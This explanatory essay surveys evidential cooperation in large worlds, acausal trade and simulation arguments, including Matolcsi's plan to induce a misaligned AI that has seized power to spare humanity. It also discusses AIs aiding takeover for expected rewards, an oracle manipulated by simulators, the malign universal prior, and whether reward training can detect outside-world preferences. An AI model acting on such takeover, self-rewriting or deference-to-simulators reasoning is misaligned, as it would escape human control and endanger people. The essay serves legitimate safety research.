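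Some agents might be inclined to do the opposite of what Ada does, but Oesterheld thinks there can't be enough of them to matter. Suppose each agent either helps or doesn't. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. For n such agents, the average covariance between two of them, a measure of how much their choices vary together, can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), which is almost zero for a large n. This is a good argument about the average agent, but it doesn't show that Ada's own correlations are typical. Oesterheld grants that the details depend on how uncertain she is about them.

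### Terms of trade without a negotiation

Real agents would not all face the same choice, and they couldn't discuss what each of them owes the others. Oesterheld illustrates this with three players who own cakes and can send each other pieces, but may not communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry and has one of each. Player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla and has three vanilla cakes. Player 3 likes both equally and has one strawberry cake. If each player's less preferred flavour is worth 1 per cake (and both flavours are worth 1 to player 3), some of the possible outcomes are:

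| | No exchange | Exchange A | Exchange B | Largest total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Exchanges A and B are both better for everyone than keeping the cakes, but player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B. If player 2 sends cakes according to B while player 1 expects A, someone will end up worse off than they expected.

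Oesterheld proposes that all the cooperators maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. The weights should give everyone an equal gain from the compromise if everyone adopts it. An unweighted sum won't work because maximising it leaves player 3 with no cake.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum of their values to reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Suppose Ada, who wants forests, can plant one forest or build 1.5 libraries, and Omar, who wants libraries, can build one library or plant 1.5 forests. If each gives their own good twice the weight of the other's, Ada values the forest at 2 and the libraries at 1.5, so she plants the forest. Omar likewise builds his library, and each gets 1 unit of what they want. With equal weights,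 they would have helped each other and each would have got 1.5.

But Treutlein disagrees with choosing the weights by first putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, because the resulting compromise can leave some agents worse off than no compromise would. He prefers to treat the problem as bargaining. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome with the largest product of gains over what the players would get without a deal. The product is 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 for exchange A and 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 for exchange B, so it selects B over A. Counting player 1's utility in units a tenth the size multiplies both products by ten, so the Nash solution still selects B, whereas a plain sum would switch from B to A. Because the Nash solution follows from plausible axioms, Treutlein thinks it could be a focal point, an outcome people settle on without talking because it stands out.

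Treutlein also needs an equilibrium concept that allows for correlated choices. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player does best given what the others do, so Ada and Omar both keep their land. A *dependency equilibrium*, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced, is a joint belief about everyone's acts under which every act a player might take maximizes her expected utility, given that she takes it. Suppose Ada and Omar are almost certain that they will both help, and think that if either doesn't, neither will. Ada expects about 3 forests given that she helps and 1 given that she doesn't, so helping is a dependency equilibrium.

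Treutlein shows that any outcome better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium, including the Nash bargaining solution, is a dependency equilibrium. The result makes cooperation consistent with evidential reasoning, but it gives the players little help in choosing between exchanges A and B. They have to find the terms some other way, and their starting points may differ greatly. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that supporters of some values may be more likely than others to think of this kind of cooperation at all, or may know more about what else there is to value.

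### When there is little to gain

In Treutlein's model, each agent has a type, which consists of its values and its circumstances, and is uncertain about everyone else's type. With a very large number of agents, an agent's own contribution to its own values hardly matters. What matters is what all the agents of each type do. Cooperation benefits Ada's type if

Σ P(other type) × gain from that type's help > P(own type) × loss from own type's help.

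The sum covers every type except her own, and the probabilities are her beliefs about any given distant agent. Suppose there are only two types, Ada's and Omar's, and she assigns probability q to a distant agent being of Omar's type. With the 1-for-3 trade, cooperation benefits her when 3q > 1 − q, so q has to be above 25%. If she were certain that everyone shared her type, she would have nobody to trade with.

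Even when some trade is worthwhile, it may be worth very little. Suppose each agent has one unit of resources to divide between the two types' values, and spending an amount s on a value produces √s of it. Both types give the same probability q to a distant agent's being of the other type. Under the Nash solution, they then do the following:

| Probability q of the other type | Share spent on the other type's values | Gain compared with no trade |
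| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

As q falls, Ada expects fewer trading partners, and each one spends less on her. Treutlein calls this a "double decrease", following an earlier observation by Stuart Armstrong. If returns are logarithmic, the gain falls more slowly, because extra resources do less good for a value that already has plenty.

Cooperation can also break down because some agents would do better in a smaller group. Two agents who cooperate may stop doing something that happened to benefit a third, leaving the third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Treutlein proves that a stable agreement exists if values add up across regions and any group that leaves must expect the worst response that still makes sense for those who remain. If the others respond by pursuing their own goals, there may be no stable agreement. It isn't clear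 which response to assume, since nobody makes actual offers and there is no moment at which negotiations fail.

Separability is the condition that values add up. It fails for someone who wants average welfare to be high. In Oesterheld's example, it also fails for an agent who wants somebody, somewhere, to prove a certain theorem and doesn't care about further proofs. Whether it is worth working on the proof for that agent's sake depends on who else is already working on it.

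### Which values reach far enough

Many people have some outside preferences, but not the kind that ECL needs. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* calls your values *universe-wide* if a large enough impact outside the region that anything on Earth can causally affect would dominate your comparison of different acts. Ada's values are universe-wide because a million distant forests matter far more to her than one nearby. A gardener who is mildly pleased by the thought of distant forests, but would never trade a flowerbed for any number of them, has outside preferences that are not universe-wide.

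Finnveden considers three groups whose universe-wide values we might have reason to serve: other humans, aliens who evolved, and misaligned AI systems, whose goals are not the ones their makers intended. The case is strongest for other humans. Some altruists mainly want to bring about a good future and others mainly want to prevent suffering, and people on both sides have thought about ECL in similar ways. If someone on one side passes up a chance to benefit at the other's expense, that is evidence that distant people with the opposite priorities will do the same. Similarly, a supporter of faction A has less reason to spend money on beating faction B, because supporters of B on some other planet probably face the same decision with the roles reversed.

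Caring about aliens' values can have a smaller practical effect than it sounds. Finnveden estimates that aliens could reach all but about a third of the space humanity could settle, and that if humans died out, there is perhaps a one in three chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth. So someone who cared about aliens' values as much as their own would still have about a tenth of the original reason to prevent human extinction from causes other than AI.

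It matters whether misaligned AI systems hold universe-wide values, because distant agents could offer them something only if they do. An AI that wanted only a high number in its own computer's memory would, like Nina, have nothing to gain from distant agents. One with universe-wide values might leave humanity a solar system instead of killing everyone, if agents elsewhere valued the survival of civilisations like ours and the AI expected to gain from helping those agents. It might also trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflicts with them, which would be good for anyone who cares about those civilisations.

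ECL might even give us a reason to serve the values of distant misaligned AI systems. Finnveden considers this more speculative than cooperating with evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds probably differ more from ours and our choices may give us no evidence about theirs. He doesn't think this reason makes alignment work much less valuable. In the companion analysis *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, he guesses that ECL makes such interventions perhaps 1.5 to 10 times as valuable, and that including distant misaligned AIs adds "not much more".

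### Correlated with whom?

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) objects that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni applies this to humans and early AI systems, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too.

The large number of distant agents doesn't answer this objection. Suppose that half of the distant agents want forests, like Ada, and half want libraries, like Omar. If she helps, the chance that a distant agent also helps goes up by s if it shares her values and by r if it doesn't. Every forest-lover who switches to libraries costs her 1, and every library-lover who switches to forests gains her 3. Her own forest hardly counts among so many, so helping pays when

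3r > s.

Her choice depends on the ratio of r to s, so it doesn't change if both are a thousand times smaller than she thought. If r is only a twentieth of s, she should plant her forest, as she would have done if she had never heard of ECL.

Cooperation is more worthwhile when one act can serve many other value systems at once. There may be hundreds of them, but their number alone makes no difference, because the extra helpers are cancelled out by the need to divide help among more beneficiaries. If everyone who helps can produce 3 units for each of k other value systems by giving up 1 unit of their own, the condition becomes 3kr > s. With r at a twentieth of s, k has to be at least 7. This favours acts that nearly every kind of agent would welcome, such as making future AI systems more cooperative, over acts that serve one guess about what aliens like.

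Finnveden tentatively puts the ratio for humans with different values at 10% or more. He notes that the argument for cooperating is almost the same whatever one's values are, so accepting it should be evidence about people on both sides. But a person's particular decision may be evidence mostly about people who are especially similar to her, and sharing her values may be part of being similar. At exactly 10%, the 1-for-3 trade isn't worth making, because Ada would need to produce more than 10 libraries in place of each forest. How much weight she gives a value also depends on how many agents hold it. In another of Finnveden's examples, ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your idea of a good future, but they correlate with you half as much. Reducing suffering then becomes five times as valuable relative to creating that future.

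An earlier version of the objection gives a reason to expect a low ratio. Jim Buhler argues in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a 2023 post that he says may not reflect his current views, that when two agents' decisions are linked, it is usually because the agents have a common origin, such as shared genes or experiences. That origin will also have shaped their values. He compares them to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which are probably related, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features.

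Buhler also thinks these links are fragile. Someone might accept an argument in a good mood but reject it after lunch, or because a different person presented it. If so, it would be very hard to work out which distant agents are linked to a given human, let alone what they want. A human who tried to help them would probably waste resources that could have served her own values.

Oesterheld had anticipated part of this in 2017. In his view, evidential decision theory is compatible with a huge range of minds and values, so there is no obvious reason why only near-copies should reason alike. If accepting ECL is like doing arithmetic, two competent strangers will reach the same answer even if their values differ. Buhler's comparison with animals is more apt if acceptance depends on temperament and chance. People have long disagreed over Newcomb's problem, which suggests that human reasoning about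 such matters is fairly unlike arithmetic.

*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* replies differently, arguing that agents can make one very general decision instead of many specific ones. Any agent who has thought about the matter can consider committing to serve the combined values of everyone who makes the same commitment. The defenders expect this option to occur to many kinds of agents, and think these agents would all be in reasonably similar positions when deciding whether to take it. Ada and Omar may have different land and skills, but this matters little to the general decision.

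A commenter doubts that people can commit themselves in this way. Suppose Ada makes the commitment today and next year has a chance to build three libraries in place of a forest. By then she knows what she committed to, and building the libraries seems to be evidence mainly about agents with a similar history who face a similar choice. She could try to change her values permanently, perhaps by spending time with library-lovers, but the commenter would be wary of doing anything irreversible because of such a confusing argument. The difficulty of committing seems serious for humans, but less so for an agent that can rewrite its own goals or build a successor with different ones.

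The defenders accept that there may be several separate clusters of correlated agents, and that knowledge can also remove the correlation. If a distant superintelligence already knows exactly what humans did, our choices can't give it new evidence. They advise people not to work out the details now and to favour acts that would suit a broad range of agents. They also report Oesterheld's estimate that acting on ECL benefits his values about as much as a 1.5- to 5-fold increase in the resources of everyone in a similar position who shares them. That figure depends on the disputed ratio, and if DiGiovanni is right, the multiplier could be very close to 1.

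### Agents that predict their own acts

The debate so far has relied on intuitions about how similar minds behave. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when an agent should treat its own act as evidence about others. Standard theories of learning agents, including AIXI, treat the agent as separate from the environment it predicts. In the paper's framework, the agent's hypotheses are about whole universes that contain it, and it predicts its own acts as well as its observations.

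Suppose such an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma and is unsure what it will do. Some of its hypotheses say that the other player runs a similar program. When the agent considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which programs like its own cooperate, so it expects more cooperation from the other player. Against an exact copy it can therefore choose to cooperate, as evidential decision theory recommends. The paper defines new equilibria for agents that reason like this, similar to Spohn's dependency equilibria. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents approximately reach such an equilibrium as they interact, provided each gave some weight to the true universe from the start.

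That condition is hard to meet, because each agent's hypotheses have to include agents that are forming hypotheses about it. A predictor has been constructed that meets it while still covering every universe a program could produce.

The expectation of similarity comes from the agent's prior. Suppose one agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. Describing two unrelated agents of that size takes 2,000 bits, while describing two identical agents might take 1,000 bits plus another 20 to specify the second copy. The universal prior therefore strongly favours a universe with the identical pair. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment. They take this to show that reasoning from one's similarity to others is part of preferring simple explanations and needs no special assumption.

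This supports the third premise of the argument for ECL, at least for idealised agents. It doesn't settle the dispute with DiGiovanni, because it leaves open how much of the information concerns agents with different values. The paper mentions two ways agents come to be similar. They may have a common source, as when several AI systems are copies of one model, but then they will often have similar goals too. Or they may independently reach the same solution to a similar problem, which seems more promising for trade between strangers. A further limitation is that the guarantee about equilibria concerns agents that learn from continued interaction, and Ada will never receive observations from Omar's galaxy.

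The framework doesn't supply the fifth premise either. An agent's reward is part of what it perceives, as in the original version of AIXI, so the agent cares only about the rewards it receives. It may cooperate with a copy of itself that can affect those rewards, but like Nina, it has no use for three forests in another galaxy.

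## Preferences about what lies inside or outside a simulation

Omar can never send Ada anything, so his help is worth something to her only because she cares about his galaxy. The operators of a simulation have more power over the agents inside it, and can even copy an agent out and give it property in their own world. An agent that suspects it is in a simulation therefore has an ordinary causal reason to ask what the operators want. How far it should act on that reason depends on whether it cares about what happens inside the simulation, outside it, or both.

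### Four agents that may be in a simulation

Suppose an AI that can make paperclips gives probability s to being in a simulation. It might want any of four things. (Base reality is the level of the world that is not itself simulated.)

- A *local* agent values paperclips only on its own level, whichever level that is.
- A *base-only* agent values paperclips only in base reality.
- An *all-levels* agent values paperclips wherever they are.
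- A *survival* agent wants only to keep running, or to keep having rewarding experiences.

The AI can either build a factory that makes 100 paperclips on its own level, or print a message that would persuade any operators of the simulation to make 5 on their level. The local agent counts only paperclips on its own level, so it values the factory at 100 and the message at 0. Learning that it is probably in a simulation changes its expectations, since the operators might shut the simulation down, but not its preferences.

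Assuming the operators are in base reality, the base-only agent values the factory at 100(1 − s) and the message at 5s. At s = 90%, these values are 10 and 4.5, so it still builds the factory, although it thinks the paperclips will probably count for nothing. It prints the message only if s is above about 95%.

The all-levels agent values the factory at 100 and the message at 5s, so it builds the factory too. The possibility of being in a simulation would matter more to it if the operators' world were vastly larger than its own, because a little influence there could then outweigh everything inside the simulation.

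The news affects the survival agent most, because its future now depends on the operators. It therefore chooses whichever act makes them more likely to keep it running.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that people use this uncertainty to protect themselves from a misaligned (or "unaligned") AI. The plan has four steps:

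1. A civilisation that succeeded in aligning its AI spreads through space and simulates many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. The simulations are good enough that a young AI can't tell them from reality.
2. In some of them, an unaligned AI takes over, and the operators watch what it does.
3. If it leaves the humans alive and free, and rewrites its own code so that it always will, the operators give it 10 planets in their own universe.
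4. If it harms the humans, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

An AI that has taken over the real Earth can't rule out being in one of these simulations. Sparing the humans costs it 1 planet in base reality and earns it 10 planets if it is in a simulation, so it should spare them when

10s > 1 − s, or s > 1/11 ≈ 9.1%.

The AI has to rewrite its code early. Once it has settled several galaxies, it will be fairly sure that it isn't in a simulation, because nobody would bother to simulate so much. By then, the rewritten code will prevent it from wanting to harm the people on Earth.

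The condition applies to an AI that counts planets both inside and outside the simulation and gains nothing inside it by refusing to spare the humans. If the operators let an uncooperative AI keep its simulated planet, an AI that spared the humans would give up 1 planet whether or not it was in a simulation, and s would have to exceed 10%.

| Agent | Value of the 10 outside planets | When it spares the humans |
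| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 0 | Never for this reward |
| Base-only | 10 if the operators are in base reality | s > 1/11, or more if they may not be |
| All-levels | 10 | s > 1/11 |
| Survival | Whatever they add to its chance of surviving | Possibly at a very low s |

The operators could persuade a local agent by offering it simulated planets. It might also accept the original offer if "its own level" means wherever it is at the time, since it would be in the operators' world when it received the planets. For a base-only agent, the offer is worth less if the operators may be in a simulation too. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that they are in base reality, the prize is worth 2, and s has to exceed one third.

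Matolcsi suggests different terms for a survival agent. The simulation's operators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that was aligned with humans and would protect the agent. They would give it a 50% chance if it merely spared the humans, and at most 25% if it didn't cooperate. Let s be the agent's probability that it is in a simulation. If sparing the humans lowers its chance of surviving in base reality by 1 percentage point, it should spare them when 0.25s > 0.01(1 − s), or when s is above about 4%. If handing over power lowers that chance by 10 points, it should prefer that to merely sparing the humans when s is above about 15%. In the discussion below the essay, Matolcsi conceded that this better bargain would probably fail, because other simulators could also make offers to such an easily satisfied AI.

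The people who make this trade must also care about what happens outside their own world. They give up 10 planets in a world where everyone survived to save one Earth in a world where their counterparts lost control. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible, and thinks it grows in proportion to resources, would refuse. Matolcsi has some sympathy for that view but also doesn't want friends and their children to be killed, and would give up 10 planets to prevent it.

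### Does the number of simulations matter?

Nate Soares argued in an essay that clever simulation arguments won't persuade a superintelligence to spare us. In a later reply to Matolcsi, he objected that an AI that cares about the world beyond its senses doesn't need to count how many of its instances are in simulations. Suppose humans align their AI in only a billionth of quantum branches, by weight, but run a trillion simulations in each. The simulated AIs then outnumber the real ones by 1,000 to 1. But the humans still control only a billionth of the resources, and running more simulations doesn't give them more to offer.

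The algebra supports Soares on this. Let a be the weight of the worlds where humans succeed and b the weight of those where the AI takes over. In each successful world, the humans run N simulations and pay each cooperative AI g planets. If the AI sets its probability by counting instances, s/(1 − s) = Na/b, and the condition gs > 1 − s becomes

a × Ng > b.

Only the total number of planets humans give, Ng, matters. Giving 10 planets to each of a million AIs is as persuasive as giving 10 million planets to one. If humans succeed in 10% of worlds and fail in 90%, they need to give more than 9 planets in total. If they succeed in a billionth of worlds, they need to give more than a billion.

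Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who defended much of the proposal, agrees that such an AI wouldn't care how many simulations anyone ran. The humans would only need to predict accurately whether it would have spared them. Matolcsi accepts this but expects that the first AI to take over might follow something closer to causal decision theory. A causal AI has no reason to care about a prediction made elsewhere, but it does have reason to care that it may be in a simulation, like Aaronson's simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem. Running many simulations takes few resources compared with the payments, so Matolcsi would run them to persuade both kinds of AI.

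A survival agent might reasonably count instances, because each one has its own survival at stake. Soares thinks the agent should treat the plan as a threat, because the operators create these instances only to influence it. It does better to be the kind of AI that ignores such instances, since nobody would then have a reason to create them. Matolcsi replies that the plan is meant to leave every instance glad to exist, including those that get only a server. This is a good answer for the offer of planets but a weaker one for the survival terms, under which the operators would probably switch off an AI that refused.

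These disagreements are about what the AI values and how it makes decisions. Studying the AI might settle them, but learning more about the universe wouldn't.

### Who would pay, and how much?

Other objections are factual, and the first is about how often humanity succeeds. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance of success without thinking that it succeeds in 20% of branches. It may succeed in almost all branches or almost none, and the person may not know which. Soares suggested that if success required 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the successful branches would have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, or one part in 4 × 10²². Even by trading away everything they had, the survivors could then hardly obtain a single star for the humans in the branches where humanity failed.

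Matolcsi answers that the survivors' history could have split from ours decades or even centuries ago, as long as they were similar enough to make the same offer. Matolcsi also doubts that the chance of success is so low even starting from today. If a year of one researcher's work can noticeably change the odds, so can an illness that keeps the researcher from working for a month, and tiny physical differences can determine who falls ill. Soares agrees that if we go back 50 years, it is very likely that some branches succeed. But survivors whose history split from ours that long ago would have many more lost worlds to save, and less reason to choose ours.

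Greenblatt proposes an insurance scheme that would include aliens. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to their AI, and each promises to spend up to a thousandth of its future resources on saving the others if it succeeds. All three fail only one time in eight, so if the contributions are large enough, each civilisation's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. Soares compares the less competent civilisations to a lifelong smoker who applies for insurance with a tumour already in his throat. The more competent civilisations can work out that they are safer, and the failures may all have the same cause. Greenblatt replies that everyone would want to make the deal before finding out, as in a counterfactual mugging that depends on a digit of pi. This part of the dispute is about decision theory, because a civilisation that already knows it is safe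 may have no selfish reason to contribute.

Soares also doubted that the survivors could tell which AIs had really arisen. If they could only guess among vastly many plausible ones, almost all their offers would go to AIs that had never arisen. Matolcsi pointed out that a young AI is just as uncertain about which AIs are likely to arise, and after further discussion Soares withdrew the objection. The survivors could also wait until real aliens nearby were about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that one. But Soares thinks they might as well trade openly for the aliens' lives, and that whoever traded for ours might have strange plans for us.

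Other simulators may offer opposite rewards. For example, an AI that has taken over could simulate younger AIs and reward those that ignore the humans. *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis from Redwood Research, raises the related possibility that an AI might help with a takeover because it expects later AIs to reward it. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 30% chance that friendly simulators will give it 10 planets for sparing the humans, and a 28% chance that hostile ones will give it 10 for not sparing them. Sparing them is then worth 10 × 0.30 = 3. Not sparing them is worth 10 × 0.28 + 0.42 = 3.22, because there is also a 42% chance that the AI is in base reality and keeps the one planet it has. The AI therefore does not spare them, but it would if the chance of hostile simulators were 20%.

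Matolcsi expects humans to outbid their rivals for Earth. Some people would give up many distant planets to save one inhabited by humans, whereas an AI that values all planets equally has no reason to trade ten for one. That seems right about AIs that only want more planets, but some simulators might have special plans for Earth.

The promise also has to be credible. Dai doubts that anything we do now could bind our descendants, and compares the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thinks an adult would probably keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. Dai replies that this is a small sacrifice only because extra money does most people less and less good, and that future utilitarians might have a valuable use for every planet. Another commenter suggests that the AI would assign a 50% chance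 to the promise being kept. The prize would then be worth 5 planets, and s would need to exceed 1/6.

The main loss to an AI from sparing Earth may be delay, since it might want to turn the whole planet into factories as fast as possible and send out probes before more galaxies move out of reach. Using an estimate of Ord's, Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay would lose the AI one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or at most one part in a hundred million if aliens are also expanding towards us. Greenblatt suggests offering the AI a millionth of a universe in return for something that loses it less than a hundred-millionth. With those figures, the AI should accept if s is above 1/101, or about 1%.

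The AI would have to give up much more if the deal also required it to change how it took over. An AI that is racing against rivals might kill billions of people to win, and Matolcsi grants that the offer wouldn't prevent this. The AI might also not take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. So the argument gives some hope that an AI would leave survivors, but much less hope that its takeover would be peaceful.

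### Acting through one's simulated copies

People also face the question of how much simulations matter. In 2010, Wei Dai suggested that someone who may have copies in simulations should think of herself as all of them and choose for all of them. She could still act mostly as if she were in base reality, because her actions there probably have the largest and most lasting effects.

Fifteen years later, Dai considers influence through simulated copies about as important as influence in base universes, and gives four reasons:

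- Some universes probably have far more computing power than ours, and so contain more simulations.
- Simulators could have many motives besides an interest in their ancestors, including trade, entertainment, altruism, and curiosity about aliens or their philosophical ideas.
- Dai has been fortunate in ways that seem more likely in a simulation.
- Humanity seems to be heading into the development of advanced AI without paying attention to important ideas, so trying to influence base reality looks less worthwhile.

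Suppose a good decision is worth 100 in base reality and 0.01 in each simulation. The decisions of 10 simulated copies are then worth 0.1 in total, and those of 10,000 copies are worth 100, as much as the decision in base reality. The first two reasons are about the number of copies. Personal good luck is weaker evidence of being in a simulation, since some people in base reality are lucky too. Dai now writes partly for any simulators who might be reading, but says the reasoning is very difficult and calls the conclusion a best guess.

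In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi takes a view closer to Dai's earlier position. Simulators might be especially interested in how people think about simulations, and might simulate one person for an hour instead of the whole Earth. Matolcsi, alone in a small room and writing about simulations, therefore thinks it likely that nothing exists beyond the room and its occupant. Matolcsi also sees some chance that the simulators will write "thanks for your work" in the sky before they end the simulation, but would turn down a $100 bet that the message will appear, because the winnings would be useless if it did.

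Matolcsi thinks people should weight each possibility by how much their choice matters there as well as by how likely it is. This makes sense for someone with preferences about what happens at every level, simulated or not, but Matolcsi has no good answer for a selfish person. A selfish person has to know which copies count as her before she can decide what to do.

### Deceiving an AI that only predicts

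Simulators might find it easiest to influence an AI whose only goal is to predict its own observations. Matolcsi imagines humans using such an oracle to decide whether to go to war with some aliens or accept the aliens' unfair demands. The humans ask it how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later.

Suppose that in base reality, there is a 90% chance that the president would approve after a war and a 20% chance after giving in. The oracle thinks there is an 80% chance that it is in a simulation that takes little compute and is run by beings who prefer the aliens. These beings would show the oracle an approving president if it advised giving in and a disapproving one if it advised war.

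| | War | Giving in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The oracle's prediction | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 = 84% |
| Base reality counts 1,000 times as much | about 90% | about 20% |

The oracle reports the first row, and the humans give in. The oracle has been honest, and its reasoning may be correct. The humans mistakenly asked how likely approval was, when they cared much more about the outcome in base reality, where whole planets were at stake. The second row takes this into account. A commenter suggests building an oracle whose goal is to give accurate answers to its makers in base reality. It would ignore its performance in simulations, as a base-only agent ignores simulated paperclips.

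The universal prior, which gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program can produce, may be open to the same kind of manipulation. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's account of an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, goes roughly as follows:

1. Some very short programs produce universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of those beings care about what happens in other universes.
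3. They work out which parts of their universe a short program could most easily read off as its output, and take control of those parts.
4. There they write accurate predictions of what someone in another universe will observe, so a person who predicts with the universal prior comes to trust their program.
5. When that person faces an important decision, they change the predictions to get the result they want.

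Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent beings in it. The Game of Life, for example, might need about 16 bytes, including a starting pattern and a way to read the output. The observations that pick out one important decision in our world probably contain at least a million bytes. A program that describes our world directly therefore isn't obviously shorter than one that runs the beings' universe. The deception doesn't make the second program longer, because the beings decide on it themselves.

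One objection is that beings with opposite aims would cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest universe might have most of the influence over any particular decision. Or, if 100 universes had equal influence, each could intervene with a 1% chance and otherwise leave the decision to the others. Another objection is that predicting other universes takes a lot of computing power, which the beings could use for something they value in their own universe. Whether they would make the predictions anyway depends on how much computing power they have and how strong their preferences about other universes are.

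Cole Wyeth was sceptical of the argument but later took it more seriously, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He calls the universe that makes the predictions Predictoria and the one that tries to influence it Adversaria. He quotes a comment by Dai about what happens if Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Suppose the program for the real Predictoria takes 1,000 bits, and the program for each simulation takes 1,020 because it also has to describe Adversaria's different starting point. Each simulation then has about a millionth of the real Predictoria's weight, but all the simulations together have about a million times its weight.

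Wyeth's view changed because the universal prior doesn't assume that anything is doing the predicting. Under that prior, the observations might come from the inside of a star, so explaining why they come from a machine that makes decisions takes extra bits. Adversaria simulates only decision-makers, so its program needs almost no extra bits for this.

Wyeth still doubts that the attack would work. Adversaria would have to be simple and develop intelligent life fairly early. Its inhabitants would need enormous computing power and would have to care a great deal about other mathematically possible universes. They might also have to coordinate with rivals. Each important moment that passes without interference counts against the theory that Adversaria is in control. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior isn't dangerous in practice. No computer can run the full method, so any real system would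 use an approximation, and it is unclear whether the argument applies to approximations.

In the comments, one reader defends a version that considers only programs of limited length and running time, because its total prediction error has a known upper bound. Another replies that, even with this bound, a program could predict correctly until the moment when a false prediction mattered most. That seems right, since a single wrong answer could be disastrous if people relied on it for a large enough decision.

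### The cosmic host

Young AIs and oracles have to guess what particular simulators want. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks how an AI should behave towards all such powerful beings together. He uses *cosmic host* to mean the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might include advanced civilisations, superintelligent AIs, simulators or a god. Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because it could exist in several independent ways: we may be in a simulation, the universe may be infinite or extremely large, there may be other universes, or some religion may be true. Humans might also create a member of the host themselves.

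The host can influence what happens in a region it doesn't control. Suppose the host makes paperclips in a distant galaxy only if it predicts that an AI in such a region will treat its neighbours well. The AI then has a reason to behave well if it cares about paperclips in that galaxy, but not if it cares only about its own region. Some agents also start out beyond the host's reach and come within it later, for example when a civilisation meets more advanced aliens.

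Bostrom suggests that members of the host may share norms, either because advanced minds tend to develop similar values or because they cooperate by predicting one another. He also considers it possible that they are in conflict or have nothing to do with each other. If there are norms, he thinks we should design any superintelligence to respect them. This is partly for prudence, since the host might treat us according to how we behave, but he also gives moral reasons that don't depend on reward. For example, a passenger in a sleeping compartment on a train may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to insist on closing it.

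An AI's goal can be worded the same way as the host's and still be no use to the host. If every superintelligence wants high reward for itself, a new one with the same desire does nothing for the others. They would prefer a newcomer that wanted *them* to get high reward. Bostrom thinks the host may care even more about whether a new AI is cooperative and easily satisfied. Human values seem fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. The host might therefore prefer that we solve the alignment problem, though Bostrom also thinks it would oppose delays that made us much more likely never to build superintelligence.

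The main difficulty is that nobody knows what the host wants. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than us at working this out and recommends humility in the meantime. But an AI that relied heavily on its estimate could be vulnerable in the same way as the oracle. Matolcsi remarks that all possible simulators would want us to hand power to an AI that works out their values and serves them. An AI fully aligned with the host would be fairly close to that, and researchers have already tried steering language models towards this kind of deference. Bostrom's extreme case is a superintelligence that would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist, though it would have to conclude this without ever having heard from the host.

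## Whether training could instil such preferences and tests could detect them

Matolcsi's offer of ten planets could persuade only an AI that cares about planets outside its own world. Developers can't look up whether it does, because nobody writes down a modern AI's preferences as a utility function. In pretraining, a language model such as Anthropic's Claude learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts many tasks, and an automated grader gives each attempt (an episode) a score (the reward). The training program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

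### Three models with the same score

Suppose three models help people write code, and each assigns a utility of 10 to a useful answer and 4 to a careless one. They differ only in their preferences about Ada's distant colony, which none of them can affect and which each thinks has a 60% chance of thriving. The first is indifferent to whether the colony thrives, the second assigns its thriving a utility of 20, and the third assigns it −20 because it prefers that the colony fail.

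| | Useful answer | Careless answer | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No interest in the colony | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wants it to thrive | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| Wants it to fail | −2 | −8 | 6 |

All three give the useful answer and earn the same reward. The general argument goes like this:

1. Reward favours one model over another only if they behave differently in some episode.
2. Suppose two utility functions differ only by a separable term for an outside fact. A model that sees no acausal influence on that fact will rank its acts in the same way under either function.
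3. So models with these two functions behave identically in every episode and earn the same reward.
4. So reward can't select between them, and nobody can tell from their behaviour which one training has produced.

The second step is the same cancellation that kept Ada's choices from revealing her wish about distant galaxies. It holds however large the term is, and whether the wish is kind or malicious.

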